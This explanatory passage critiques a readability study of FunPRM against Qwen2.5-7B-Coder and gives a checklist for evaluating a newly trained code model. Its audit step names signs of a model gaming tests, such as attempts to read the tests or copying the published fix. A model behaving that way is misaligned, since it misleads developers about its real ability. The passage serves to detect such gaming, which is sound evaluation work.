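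Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller comparison that separates readability from correctness, to test whether people prefer programs divided into functions, each with a description, as FunPRM's prompt requires. They took 100 LiveCodeBench problems that both FunPRM and the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, had solved, and 100 that both had failed. Three graduate-level computer science researchers chose between the two programs for each problem, judging correct programs on readability and incorrect ones on how easy they would be to reuse or fix. They chose FunPRM's programs more often in both groups.

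Both programs in a pair had the same test result, so correctness on the tests doesn't explain the judges' preference. But the study doesn't show that FunPRM's scoring model picks more readable code, because the prompt alone could explain the preference. A fair control would give the base model the same prompt and choose one of its eight programs at random. The functions and descriptions also make FunPRM's programs easy to recognise, so judges who expect good code to look like this may prefer them before reading them closely.

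One problem in the paper is to find a particular letter in a string that keeps growing. The base model's solution does everything in one short function with comments, while FunPRM's moves the letter shifting into a second function. Some programmers would find the shorter version easier to follow. Measuring how long people take to modify each program, and the errors they make, would test readability better than asking which one looks clearer.

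### Checking a newly trained model

A developer who has just trained a policy on code can begin with cheap automatic checks and leave the expensive human comparison until last:

1. **Run hidden tests.** The developer gives the new policy and the SFT model the same problems, number of attempts, tools and time limits. The problems should be newer than both models' training data, or private. For tasks based on real projects, the developer should remove later commits from the history and block access to the published fix.
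2. **Audit failures and suspicious passes.** For a sample of failures, an engineer checks whether the tests rejected a correct program. Suspicious passes include solutions to tasks that seem impossible from the description, code that matches the original fix word for word and attempts to read the tests. The engineer should also read some ordinary passes at random, because weak tests leave no other sign. If 60 random passes are all sound, the true share of false ones is probably below 5 percent.
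3. **Measure other qualities.** Automatic checks can show whether the programs follow the user's instructions, how fast they run and whether they contain known security flaws. A reward model such as the one from Paul and colleagues can help with readability, but it should not be the same one that the developer used in training.
4. **Ask developers to compare programs.** The comparison follows the same procedure as for dialogue, except that the developers should be able to run both programs. For readability, the developer should use problems that both models solved. An overall preference needs a random sample of all problems, including those on which one model failed.

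If the developer changes the tests because of the audit, both models have to be rerun on the corrected set. Removing only the tasks that the new policy failed unfairly would raise its score but leave the SFT model's unfair failures in place.
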